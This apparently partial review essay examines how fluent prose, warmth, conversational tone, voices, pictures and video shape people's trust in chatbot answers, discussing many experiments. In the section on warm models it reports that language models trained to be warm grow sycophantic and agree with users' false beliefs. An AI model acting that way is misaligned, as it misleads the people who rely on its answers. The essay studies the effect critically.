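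People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood, and experimenters have taught them this by showing them many statements in which the clearly printed ones were false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that this was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. People who had learned to distrust statements in clear colours also went on believing repeated ones. A chatbot user who has learned to ignore polished prose may therefore still give weight to an answer because it is familiar.

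The effect of repetition also depends on the wording of the question. Corneille and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a statement had previously appeared as fake news on social media, and repetition made them more likely to say yes. When the question did not mention fake news, repetition made the statements seem true, as usual.

People also respond more strongly to changes in ease than to a constant level of it. Fluency effects are larger when each participant sees both easy and difficult statements than when each sees only one kind. This may limit the effect of fluency in AI output, because someone who reads only one assistant's polished answers has no clumsy ones for comparison and may soon stop responding to the polish. Polish could have more influence on someone who reads an assistant's answer next to a badly written web page or a colleague's hurried note.

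### Whether difficulty makes people think harder

The evidence so far shows that making a statement easier to read can make people more likely to believe it. Many writers add a separate claim, that difficulty makes people think more carefully. If that is true, fluent AI text also removes a reason to check what it says.

In four experiments, Alter et al. (2007) gave people text in degraded or hard-to-read type, or had them furrow their brows while they worked. These people relied less on first impressions and superficial cues, and were better at judging whether conclusions followed from premises. Alter et al. concluded that difficulty serves as an alarm that starts analytic thinking.

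In the best-known experiment, 40 Princeton students answered three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Among students who read the questions in normal type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint type.

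Other researchers could not reproduce this. Thompson and colleagues (2013) ran five experiments with similar reasoning problems and found that hard-to-read type had no effect on accuracy or on how confident people felt. People spent longer on the problems but did not change their answers. In two further experiments with the trick questions, hard-to-read type helped only people of high cognitive ability. Meyer and colleagues (2015) then pooled the Princeton data with the results of 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. They found that hard-to-read type made no difference to how many problems people solved, and they found no setting or group, including people of high ability, in which it reliably helped.

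Hard-to-read type therefore seems to slow people down without making them reason better. Schwarz et al. still hold that difficulty can signal a problem and lead people to look more closely. They cite other kinds of evidence, including experiments in which people relied less on intuition in unrelated tasks after seeing pictures of a bride and groom dressed in purple. The idea may be right in some such form, but the experiment that made it famous no longer supports it.

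This weakens one half of premise 2, the claim that fluency removes triggers for doubt. If awkward presentation seldom made people examine a text more closely, smoothing it out reduces scrutiny only a little. This is also a reason to be cautious about adding friction to reduce overreliance, at least where the friction only makes the text harder to read.

The experiments with type, however, do not cover difficulty caused by faults in the content. The invented *Varghese* opinion, for example, is hard to follow where one man's case turns into another's, and smoother writing would hide this clue that something is wrong. If language models write smoothly over gaps in their knowledge, they remove such clues too. The failure of faint type to improve reasoning is not evidence that losing these clues is harmless.

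Thompson and colleagues did find that one kind of ease affected how much people thought. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* reports that the faster an answer comes to mind, the more right it feels and the less people feel they need to think further. Participants in these experiments came up with the answers themselves. An assistant's reply also gives people an answer before they have worked on the problem, and if it feels right in the same way, they may not work it out themselves. This effect would come from getting an answer at once, whatever its style, so a bare "30 days" would produce it as much as a polished paragraph.

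### Polished and elaborate writing

People who want to sound intelligent often use long words. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether this works in his 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. In one experiment, he replaced words in essays by applicants to a graduate programme with longer synonyms, and readers thought less of the applicants. Two more experiments with other texts also linked needless complexity to lower ratings of the author's intelligence. Ratings fell whether the original essay was good or bad, and Oppenheimer traced the drop to the difficulty of reading the text. In a fourth experiment, he left the words alone and used a font that was hard to read, which also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence.

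His fifth experiment used a page that looked as if the printer was low on toner, so the cause of the difficulty was obvious and irrelevant. Readers overcorrected and rated the author as more intelligent than they otherwise would have. Knowing the source of the difficulty changed their judgement, as in the experiments on belief, but didn't make it accurate.

"Polished" here therefore means easy to read, which elaborate writing often isn't. If an assistant told the tenant that "termination may be effectuated upon the furnishing of thirty days' antecedent written notification", the answer would be more elaborate than "you need to give 30 days' notice in writing" but probably less persuasive. Telling the assistant to write plainly could make a wrong answer more convincing, but it would also make the answer easier to check, since the tenant could quickly compare "30 days" with the contract.

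Oppenheimer measured what readers thought of an author, not whether they believed a claim. A reader may think a lawyer pompous and still believe the lawyer's account of a contract. Needlessly long words also differ from extra reasons and details, which lengthen a text and may impress readers in other ways.

### An eloquent chatbot with the facts wrong

The classic experiments used single sentences, usually on subjects that the participants knew little about. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), by Barbara Müller, Tibor Bosse and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands, examined the question with chatbots. Participants first had to pass a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, so they had some chance of spotting mistakes. They then read conversations with a chatbot on the same subject. The chatbot's language was either fluent or not, and its answers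 either did or did not contain hallucinations (false content that a language model presents as fact), in all four combinations.

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. In its headline, the university attributes their equal credibility to fluent language.

Such a tie can occur even when readers notice the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers give a curt, correct chatbot 5 out of 7, that fluency adds a point and that errors subtract one. An eloquent chatbot with errors would then also score 5. But an eloquent chatbot without errors would score 6, and a curt one with errors 4, so readers would still prefer correct answers within each style. They would have kept some discrimination, but their ratings would be a poor guide to accuracy across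 styles. The curt, correct chatbot and the eloquent one with errors would also tie if readers missed the errors altogether and did not care about style, because all four versions would then score 5.

Few users choose between an eloquent chatbot that is wrong and a curt one that is right. Someone who uses a single assistant reads right and wrong answers in the same fluent style, so the important comparison for them is between the two eloquent versions. The tie matters more to someone choosing between assistants, or deciding whether to believe a chatbot or a terse reference book.

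It is also uncertain whether the result comes from processing fluency. A curt answer such as "Frodo carried the Ring" can be very easy to read. An eloquent answer usually has more words and a warmer manner, and it may suggest that the chatbot has made an effort or knows the subject well. Readers could have responded to any of these. Reber and Schwarz could change only the colour of a sentence, but it is much harder to make a whole conversation more eloquent without changing anything besides how easy it is to read.

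The choice of subject has a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. The quiz makes ignorance of the books a less likely explanation for the result. The result also fits the finding that repetition can make people accept a claim about the Atlantic that they know to be false. But a mistake about a fantasy novel does the reader no harm. People rely more on content when a topic affects them, so a tenant with a deposit at risk might mark the eloquent chatbot down further for its errors.

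Readers in the study by Müller, Bosse and colleagues rated a conversation they had not taken part in and had no decision to make based on its answers, so their ratings are evidence about trust, not about reliance or scrutiny.

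## Conversational tone and warmth

Readers may have liked the eloquent chatbot in the Radboud experiment partly for its manner, which can win trust separately from well-made sentences. Suppose the tenant mentions a cat while asking about the notice period, and the assistant gets the period wrong. It could answer, "The notice period is 30 days," or "Moving with a cat is stressful, so I've had a look for you. You need to give 30 days' notice, and I'd post the letter this week." Both answers are easy to read, but the second sounds more like a helpful person.

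The second answer refers to something the tenant said. When a person does this, it usually shows that they have listened and thought about the case, so the tenant may assume that the 30 days also came from such thought. "I've had a look" suggests that somebody has read the contract. The sympathy suggests good intentions, and it may make the tenant feel rude asking for proof.

According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge one another on warmth (whether someone means to help or harm) and competence (whether they can act on that intention). An assistant that gives a tenant the wrong notice period lacks competence, but its warmth reassures the tenant about its intentions. Warmth in a person is a slightly better sign that the answer is right, because a friend who cares will usually check it.

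### Treating a chatbot as a person

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something that isn't human. Weizenbaum's secretary may have done this when she asked for privacy with ELIZA. A chatbot that says "I" and expresses sympathy encourages anthropomorphism, and the way other people describe the chatbot can encourage it too.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people watched short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Among the 470 people in the first experiment, those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions. The second experiment, with 604 people, also measured reliance. Those who saw the machine video were less likely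 to rely on logically inconsistent answers, although the video had not changed how much of a mind people attributed to the models. Reliance can therefore change without a change in anthropomorphism, so researchers can't infer an increase in one from an increase in the other.

### Rules of thumb about machines

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar's 2008 MAIN model is the best-known account of how an interface affects credibility. It is named after four aspects of a medium: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can supply cues that trigger heuristics, rules of thumb that people use to judge the content without examining it. For example, a chat window that answers follow-up questions may make people feel that someone is paying attention to them.

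One of these rules of thumb is the machine heuristic. Its positive form is the belief that machines are accurate and impartial, and its negative form is the belief that they lack human judgement, intuition and feeling. One person can hold both beliefs. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Sundar's group in which 291 people tended to trust AI more for scanning posts for red flags, and human fact-checkers more for piecing together evidence.

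A conversational tone could raise or lower trust. If the tone makes a chatbot seem less like a machine, people may stop thinking of the chatbot as a crude device that can't understand their situation, but they may also stop thinking of it as objective.

Sundar later extended his approach to AI in a framework called HAII-TIME (human–AI interaction and the theory of interactive media effects). It separates two ways a feature can influence people. They may respond to a cue, such as a warning icon, just by seeing it, or they may change their minds by doing something with the system, such as pressing a button to check an answer.

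### False health advice in a friendly voice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested both parts of this framework in a preregistered online experiment with 477 people. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), a news article from Penn State University, participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question chosen from a set of samples. The assistant replied with false information, in either a more or a less conversational style, and participants rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

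People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar argue that its manner suppressed the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to think of an assistant as a machine without judgement.

The effect on trust is better established than this explanation. An earlier conference abstract for *Chat but Verify* reports an experiment of the same design with the same number of people, but there Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to a different rule of thumb, "social presence", the feeling of being with another person. Both could contribute, but a framework that can explain a rise in trust through either one doesn't make a very precise prediction. It is also unclear why doubts about a machine's intuition or feelings would protect anyone from a false medical claim about ginger.

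All the assistant's information was false, so any extra trust in it was misplaced. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The tone might make true answers more credible by the same amount.

### Who presses the check button

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the assistant's answer, which gave eight groups of about 60 people. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to press a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to press it. The icon didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

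The people who chose to press the optional button may have been more doubtful already. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people get the optional button. Half doubt the claim about ginger and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, and the other half believe it and rate it at 5. If only the doubters press the button, those who checked will average 3 and those who didn't will average 5, even if the check changes nobody's mind. The average for all 100 would be 4, the same as without a button.

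A fair test of the optional button would therefore compare everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no check. The forced button avoids the problem of people choosing whether to check, because Liao and Sundar randomly chose who had to press it. A fall in credibility across that whole group would be good evidence that checking works, and much stronger evidence than a fall among people who volunteered to check.

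The optional button can help only the people who use it. If checking lowered a person's rating by one point and half the people checked, the average would fall by half a point. If the people who believed the claim most firmly ignored the button, it wouldn't help those who needed it most. Participants also knew they were testing an assistant, which may have made them more willing to try its buttons than they would be at home.

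As with tone, a test with only false answers can't show whether the button also makes people distrust true ones. Checking a true answer might make people more confident in it, or it might make them suspicious of everything.

### Warm answers and a search engine

Most people who use a chatbot can also look the answer up elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, included this option in an experiment in which 199 people each answered six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed its answer next to each question, and about half of the answers each person saw were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

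The experiment randomly assigned people to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's answers, so the facts stayed the same. It began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

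The table gives the estimated effect of warmth as a change in odds. For example, if someone accepts an answer once for every two times they reject it, a factor of 2 means they would accept it as often as they reject it. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if warmth made no difference, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What people did | Odds with the warm chatbot, compared with neutral | *p* |
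|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 times | 0.030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 1.9 times | 0.057 |
| Got the question right when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 times | 0.347 |
| Opened an ordinary web page | 0.6 times | 0.502 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 times | 0.751 |

For a person with average scores on everything else the researchers measured, the first row implies that warmth raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer from about 35% to about 53%. The 53% is a very imprecise estimate and could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

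In Yazan and colleagues' study, the effect of warmth was almost the same size whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the two *p*-values fall on either side of a conventional significance threshold. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot answers, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance without making people any worse at telling good answers from bad.

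It would also help explain why warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Another reason is that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose a different wrong one.

The evidence for even this general effect is modest. Yazan and colleagues had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers, and the *p*-value across all answers was 0.077. They also estimated the effect of warmth on several other outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. On the other hand, people rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one), so a colder comparison might have shown a larger effect.

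### Habitual checkers and people who never check

Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

Participants reported this trust at the end of the experiment, after seeing several wrong answers. Some may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes. If warmth raised trust, comparing people with equal trust would also hide part of the effect of warmth.

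Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate one. The estimate for ordinary web pages is compatible with warmth cutting the odds of opening one by 90% or tripling them. A warm manner could therefore still lead people to check less, as premise 4 requires. The experiment gives clearer evidence about how people used the information they had. Warmth seems to have made them side with the chatbot more often.

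Opening web pages did not predict a higher score. People who tended to consult other AI tools did score higher, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI tool. Their figures support this only weakly, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more. The people who turned to these tools may simply have been better at this kind of task.

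The tracking required a browser extension, and most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install it. Those who stayed may have been unusually trusting of technology.

Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Three said it had helped, and four counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth affects trust without people noticing. But the other 192 may not have mentioned warmth because its effect was small, or because it had no effect on most of them.

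### Tone compared with content

In Yazan and colleagues' data, a chatbot's warmth increased agreement with its answers, but correctness had a clearly larger effect. The two effects can be compared directly because they were estimated in one analysis of all the answers. The odds of agreement were about 3.1 times as high for a right answer as for a wrong one, and about 1.6 times as high for a warm answer as for a neutral one. Correctness had the larger effect partly because people could look the answers up.

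Experiments on persuasion also suggest that trust depends on what a model says. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory, and it shifted people's beliefs substantially in both cases. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more collaborative and reported more trust in AI than people whose model argued against it.

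False claims, more than a collaborative manner, probably account for most of the persuasion when the model used by Costello and colleagues promoted conspiracies. The model became far less effective at promoting them when it was told to provide only accurate information, an instruction that restricted its claims but not its tone. People may have called the model collaborative because it supported a theory they already half believed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the reasons given in conversations may also account for most of their advantage over bare hints.

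In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) studied American adults who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Wang found that how credible people considered its answers depended mainly on differences between them, such as how far they accepted the scientific consensus. People also found answers with a more positive tone more credible, but this was only a correlation.

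Tone therefore seems to have less influence than content. It can still matter a good deal when the reader can't judge the content, as with the tenant who knows nothing about contracts. A developer can also easily give every answer a warm tone, whether or not there is evidence to include in the answer.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

The comparison between tone and content holds only if a developer can change one without changing the other. Yazan and colleagues did this by having the warm chatbot rewrite finished answers, but training a model to be warm may also change the content of its answers.

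In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher at the University of Oxford used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer. They asked it for messages that might come from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with every fact unchanged. They then trained five language models further on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

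Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs is known as sycophancy.

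Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When three of the models were trained in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They wrote shorter answers than the originals, but this explained little of the difference. Asking a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

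However, Ibrahim and colleagues use "warmth" to mean more than a friendly tone. They instructed GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings, and a model trained on such replies may learn to validate beliefs as well. They acknowledge that training a model on examples of kind but honest disagreement might avoid much of the damage. All five models also date from 2024, and companies may now have training methods that make models warm without making them less accurate.

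If the trade-off does persist, warmth does harm in two ways, because users get more wrong answers and accept a larger share of them. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 15 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept 35% of the wrong ones, as in the estimate from Yazan and colleagues' data. They would accept about 5 wrong answers. If a warm version gave 7.4 more wrong answers and its users accepted 53% of all its wrong answers, they would accept about 12. Either change alone would raise the number to about 8. These figures combine different models, questions and people, so they only illustrate how the two effects would multiply.

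## Voices, faces, pictures and video

The experiments on warmth used typed text, but many assistants can also speak, show a face, or make pictures and video. The tenant might hear "you need to give 30 days' notice" in a calm voice, or watch an animated adviser explain it. The best-known theory of rich media comes from management research and does not predict that people will believe such answers too readily.

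### Media richness theory

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, argued that organisations process information to reduce uncertainty and equivocality. Uncertainty is a lack of information that people could obtain. If clerical workers keep leaving a company, for example, its managers can survey them to find out why. Equivocality means that people interpret a situation in conflicting ways and may not know what to ask. A decision about whether to buy another company can be equivocal. No data will settle it, so the managers have to talk until they agree on what the problem is.

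Daft and Lengel defined richness as the ability of information to change understanding within a given time. A medium is richer if it allows immediate feedback, carries more cues (such as tone of voice and body language), is more personal, and uses natural language instead of only numbers. They ranked face-to-face conversation as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and numeric documents.

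Their central claim is that rich media suit problems open to more than one interpretation, while lean media work well for standard data and messages everyone understands. The answer to the tenant's question is a single number, so a written line should be enough. The tenant might want a conversation about whether to move out at all.

None of this implies that rich media make people gullible. Daft and Lengel ranked conversation as the richest medium partly because immediate feedback lets people check their interpretation. On that view, richness helps people check whether they have understood a claim, though they can understand it perfectly and still not notice that it is false.

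The early evidence for the theory concerned which media managers preferred, not whether they made better decisions as a result. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Relationship Between Media Richness and Managerial Information*, Lengel and Daft found that managers tended to choose oral media when they had a lot to learn and written media when they had little. *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness* points out that the theory assumes good results when richness fits the task and bad ones when it doesn't, and describes this assumption as untested.

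The theory was also about people talking to people. A colleague's tone often shows how sure they are, but a synthetic voice may sound equally sure whether it reads out "30 days" or "60 days".

### Why people might believe a richer medium more

Premise 2 therefore needs a psychological mechanism from outside media richness theory. One candidate is the realism heuristic in Sundar's MAIN model, the rule of thumb that something is credible if it seems real ("seeing is believing"). Another is social presence, which a voice or face might produce more strongly than friendly wording does. A third is that speech and video run at their own pace. A reader can stop at "30 days" and reread the sentence, but a listener who stops to think misses what comes next or has to replay it.

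These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If people rely on realism, pictures and video of an event should make them more likely to believe it happened, but a voice reading out a fact should add little. If social presence matters, a voice or face should increase belief even when people see nothing of the event itself. If the pace of speech is the problem, people should believe false claims more when they hear them than when they read them, and the difference should disappear if the text stays on the screen.

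### False stories on WhatsApp

*Seeing Is Believing* (Sundar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the video format helped explain why doctored videos on WhatsApp had led to mob killings in India. Interviewers showed 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna a WhatsApp message containing one of three false stories, as text, audio or video. One story was about a factory making rice out of plastic. In another, villagers accused a door-to-door clothes seller of being a terrorist. The third showed the politician Arvind Kejriwal asking for votes, with the sound slowed down to make him seem drunk.

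| | Video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.58 | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| Willingness to share with family, from 1 to 7 | 4.37 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Said the story was real | 58% | 48% | 33% |

People found the video versions more credible, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Audio and text had almost the same credibility ratings, which counts against the idea that people believe speech because they can't reread it. But with only about 60 people for each format, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between audio and text.

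The results partly supported the realism heuristic. When asked why they believed or doubted the story, 26% of people who saw a video mentioned how real it seemed, compared with 10% for audio and 15% for text. One person said they had seen the plastic rice being made in front of them. But ratings of how real a story seemed explained the effect of video only among people who cared little about the issue, not across the whole sample. People who cared a lot found the text and audio versions more credible than the video. Participants rated how much they cared after seeing the story, so the format may have affected those ratings.

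It is reasonable to believe a video of plastic going into a machine more readily than a sentence about it, because for most of the history of film, faking the footage was far harder than inventing the sentence. Generative AI weakens that reason for trusting video, just as chatbots have weakened the similar reason for trusting prose that sounds expert.

### Videos compared with transcripts

In two much larger experiments, video had a modest effect on one kind of belief and a small effect on another. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,609 Americans. The first experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants either watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visual details, or received nothing.

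People who saw or read a message rated whether the event in it had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public colleges should be free. Everyone also rated how much they agreed with the message itself, in this case that public colleges should be free.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. It raised agreement with the message by only 0.08 and 0.11. If the ratings follow bell curves, then about 57% of the time a randomly chosen viewer would be more confident than a randomly chosen reader that the event happened, but only 52% or 53% of the time would the viewer agree more with the message. Across the 72 clips, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

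In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, illustrated the difference with an advertisement for stain remover. Viewers decide whether the stain really came out and whether they want to buy the product, and the two decisions needn't be closely related.

The small effect on agreement is probably the better guide for an assistant that speaks through a video avatar, because the tenant can see that the avatar said "30 days" and has to decide whether 30 is right. The larger effect matters more when an assistant offers video as evidence, such as a generated clip of a minister announcing a new tenancy law.

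Political opinions are also hard to change, whereas the tenant may have no existing opinion about notice periods. Wittenberg and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how much an avatar could persuade someone about an unfamiliar fact. But some of the extra belief in their experiments was justified. Sanders did call for free public college, so people who became more confident that he had were closer to the truth.

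### When sound and pictures expose a fake

Sound and pictures can also give people evidence that something is wrong. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*) ran five preregistered experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from deepfakes, fabricated recordings made with AI. Participants did better with audio and video than with only a transcript, and they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what the politician said. Groh and colleagues say the conventional wisdom in communication research is the opposite, that people fall for false stories more often on video.

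This result is compatible with the one from India, because a format can make people more likely to believe what they see and also better at telling real from fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people believe 60% of real speeches and 50% of fake ones when they read transcripts, and 90% of real speeches and 55% of fake ones when they watch videos. With video, they would accept slightly more fakes but be much better at telling the two apart. Sundar and colleagues used only false stories, so they could detect an increase in belief in fakes but not an improvement in telling them from real ones. Even in their experiment, some people rejected the Kejriwal story because the voice didn't sound like his, while others believed it because they could hear him speaking.

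As video and voice generators improve, the clues that help people spot fake recordings may disappear without people finding video any less credible. Groh and colleagues found that deepfakes were harder to detect when the audio came from a text-to-speech program than when a voice actor had recorded it. They first posted the work in 2022, so some of their fakes are several years older than current generators.

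The clues also concern whether a recording is genuine, not whether an answer is correct. An assistant's voice is openly synthetic, so a tenant who asks about a notice period and hears something artificial in the reply learns nothing about whether it is right. Pictures can reveal a mistake when the mistake is visible, as when an assistant draws instructions for a bookcase and leaves out a shelf. But if the assistant tells the tenant "30 days", adding a talking face doesn't help the tenant check that number.

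### Photographs that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim more believable even when it contains no evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of famous people, some fairly familiar and some obscure. Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, at a podium with microphones and a flag. For each name, half of the students judged whether the statement "This famous person is alive" was true, and the others judged "This famous person is dead". They had about three seconds to answer.

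The photographs made students more likely to answer "true", whether the statement was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. A picture of someone at a podium is hardly evidence that the person is dead, though it might suggest that the person is alive. Newman and colleagues ran the experiment with 92 students in New Zealand and repeated it with 48 in Canada. In both groups, the effect was clear for obscure names and too small to detect for familiar ones, but the difference between obscure and familiar names was reliable only in the Canadian data.

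In another experiment, 70 students judged general knowledge statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". A photograph of macadamia nuts made the statement seem truer. Again, the effect was clear only for difficult statements. Later research found that the effect could last up to two days, according to *The truthiness of visual evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013).

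Newman and colleagues also replaced the pictures with short descriptions, which for Key would have been "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions had about the same effect as the photographs, so the results don't depend on people trusting photographs in particular. The realism heuristic doesn't explain this, since a list of features doesn't look real. Newman and colleagues suggest that any related detail helps people imagine a claim or think of things that seem to support it. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) consider ease of processing the best-supported explanation, because a photograph of a thermometer, for example, makes a statement about thermometers easier to take in.

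If that is right, richness can work through the same mechanism as fluent prose, and an assistant can produce the effect without pictures. It could add a sentence about the tenant's street or the history of tenancy law. That sentence would have no bearing on the 30 days, but it might make the answer easier to imagine and so more believable.

The students in these experiments had seconds to answer, no way to look anything up and no reason to care about the result. They also saw some claims with pictures and some without. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, reproduced the effect several times but found that it varied with the context of the judgement. Someone whose assistant illustrates every answer might soon stop responding to the pictures, as people seem to do with other things that make claims easier to process.

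The 2012 experiments used real photographs that showed the subject of a claim but didn't prove it. Image generators can now produce realistic false evidence for the claim itself, such as a letter on official notepaper that confirms the 30 days. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how misleading a generated picture could be.

### Answers read aloud

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of a voice's effect. In the study, 2,165 American adults asked a simulated language model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers also varied whether each answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

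Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate. The estimates imply that a typical participant's chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" rose from about 33% to 38%. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer with other sources. The word "I" had no consistent effect, as it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers less so.

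Cohn and colleagues probably overstate how certain the voice's effect on perceived accuracy is. The reported margin of error for this effect is between a seventh and a tenth of the margins for the voice's effects on risk and checking, although all three analyses used the same people. If the margin were similar to the other two, the effect would still be unlikely to be chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than it looks. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 1,530 adults with the same design. Adding speech increased perceived accuracy consistently across four generations, from people in their late teens to people in their seventies.

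Realism can't easily explain this, because the voice didn't show what it described. The difficulty of rereading speech can't easily explain it either, because the text stayed on the screen. Social presence fits better, and people rated the system as more humanlike when it spoke, by about 0.7 points on a scale with a maximum of 25. People who found it more humanlike also found it more trustworthy, but the humanlikeness scale included a question about competence, so the two ratings were bound to overlap. If social presence had made people trust the system, the voice should also have raised its overall trustworthiness, but it didn't detectably do so.

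Repetition may also explain the effect, since people who read a sentence and hear it at the same time take it in twice, and repeated statements seem truer. To rule this out, an experiment would need a group that saw the text twice without a voice.

Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiment rated whether they would check an answer but couldn't check one. The experiment also didn't compare correct answers with incorrect ones, so it provides no evidence that a voice makes errors harder to spot.

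### Older experiments on voices and faces

Experiments on other machines suggest that the effect of a voice may depend on how well the machine performs. Torre and colleagues (2018), whose work Cohn and colleagues describe, had people invest money with a system that spoke in one of several British accents. People invested more when the voice had a standard southern English accent than when it had the regional accents of places such as Liverpool or Birmingham, but only if the system gave them good returns.

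The investors could see their returns, but a tenant may not learn that 30 days was wrong until the landlord refuses to return the deposit. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's past errors likewise reduced reliance on it only when people learned of them.

Cohn and colleagues cite Gong (2008), who found that people trusted a computer more when it had a more humanlike face. That study is much older than ChatGPT, and its faces were far simpler than those of current video avatars. It therefore doesn't show whether a more realistic face would increase trust further, or whether people would find a nearly human face unsettling and trust it less.

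### Going back over speech and video

There is less evidence about rereading. In interviews reported in *Comparing Attitudes Toward Different Consent Mediums*, some people said they had wanted to review part of a video but felt that rewinding it would waste time. But one participant liked having to watch from beginning to end because it meant taking in all the content, which someone skimming a document may not do. Two participants said that hearing a human voice gave them confidence.

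These are opinions about video, not measurements of what people noticed. A proper test would give some people a wrong answer only as speech and others the same answer only as text, and count how many in each group caught the mistake or checked the answer. Sundar and colleagues came closest to this by comparing audio with text. They found almost no difference in credibility, but didn't record whether people checked anything.

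### Finding information in videos

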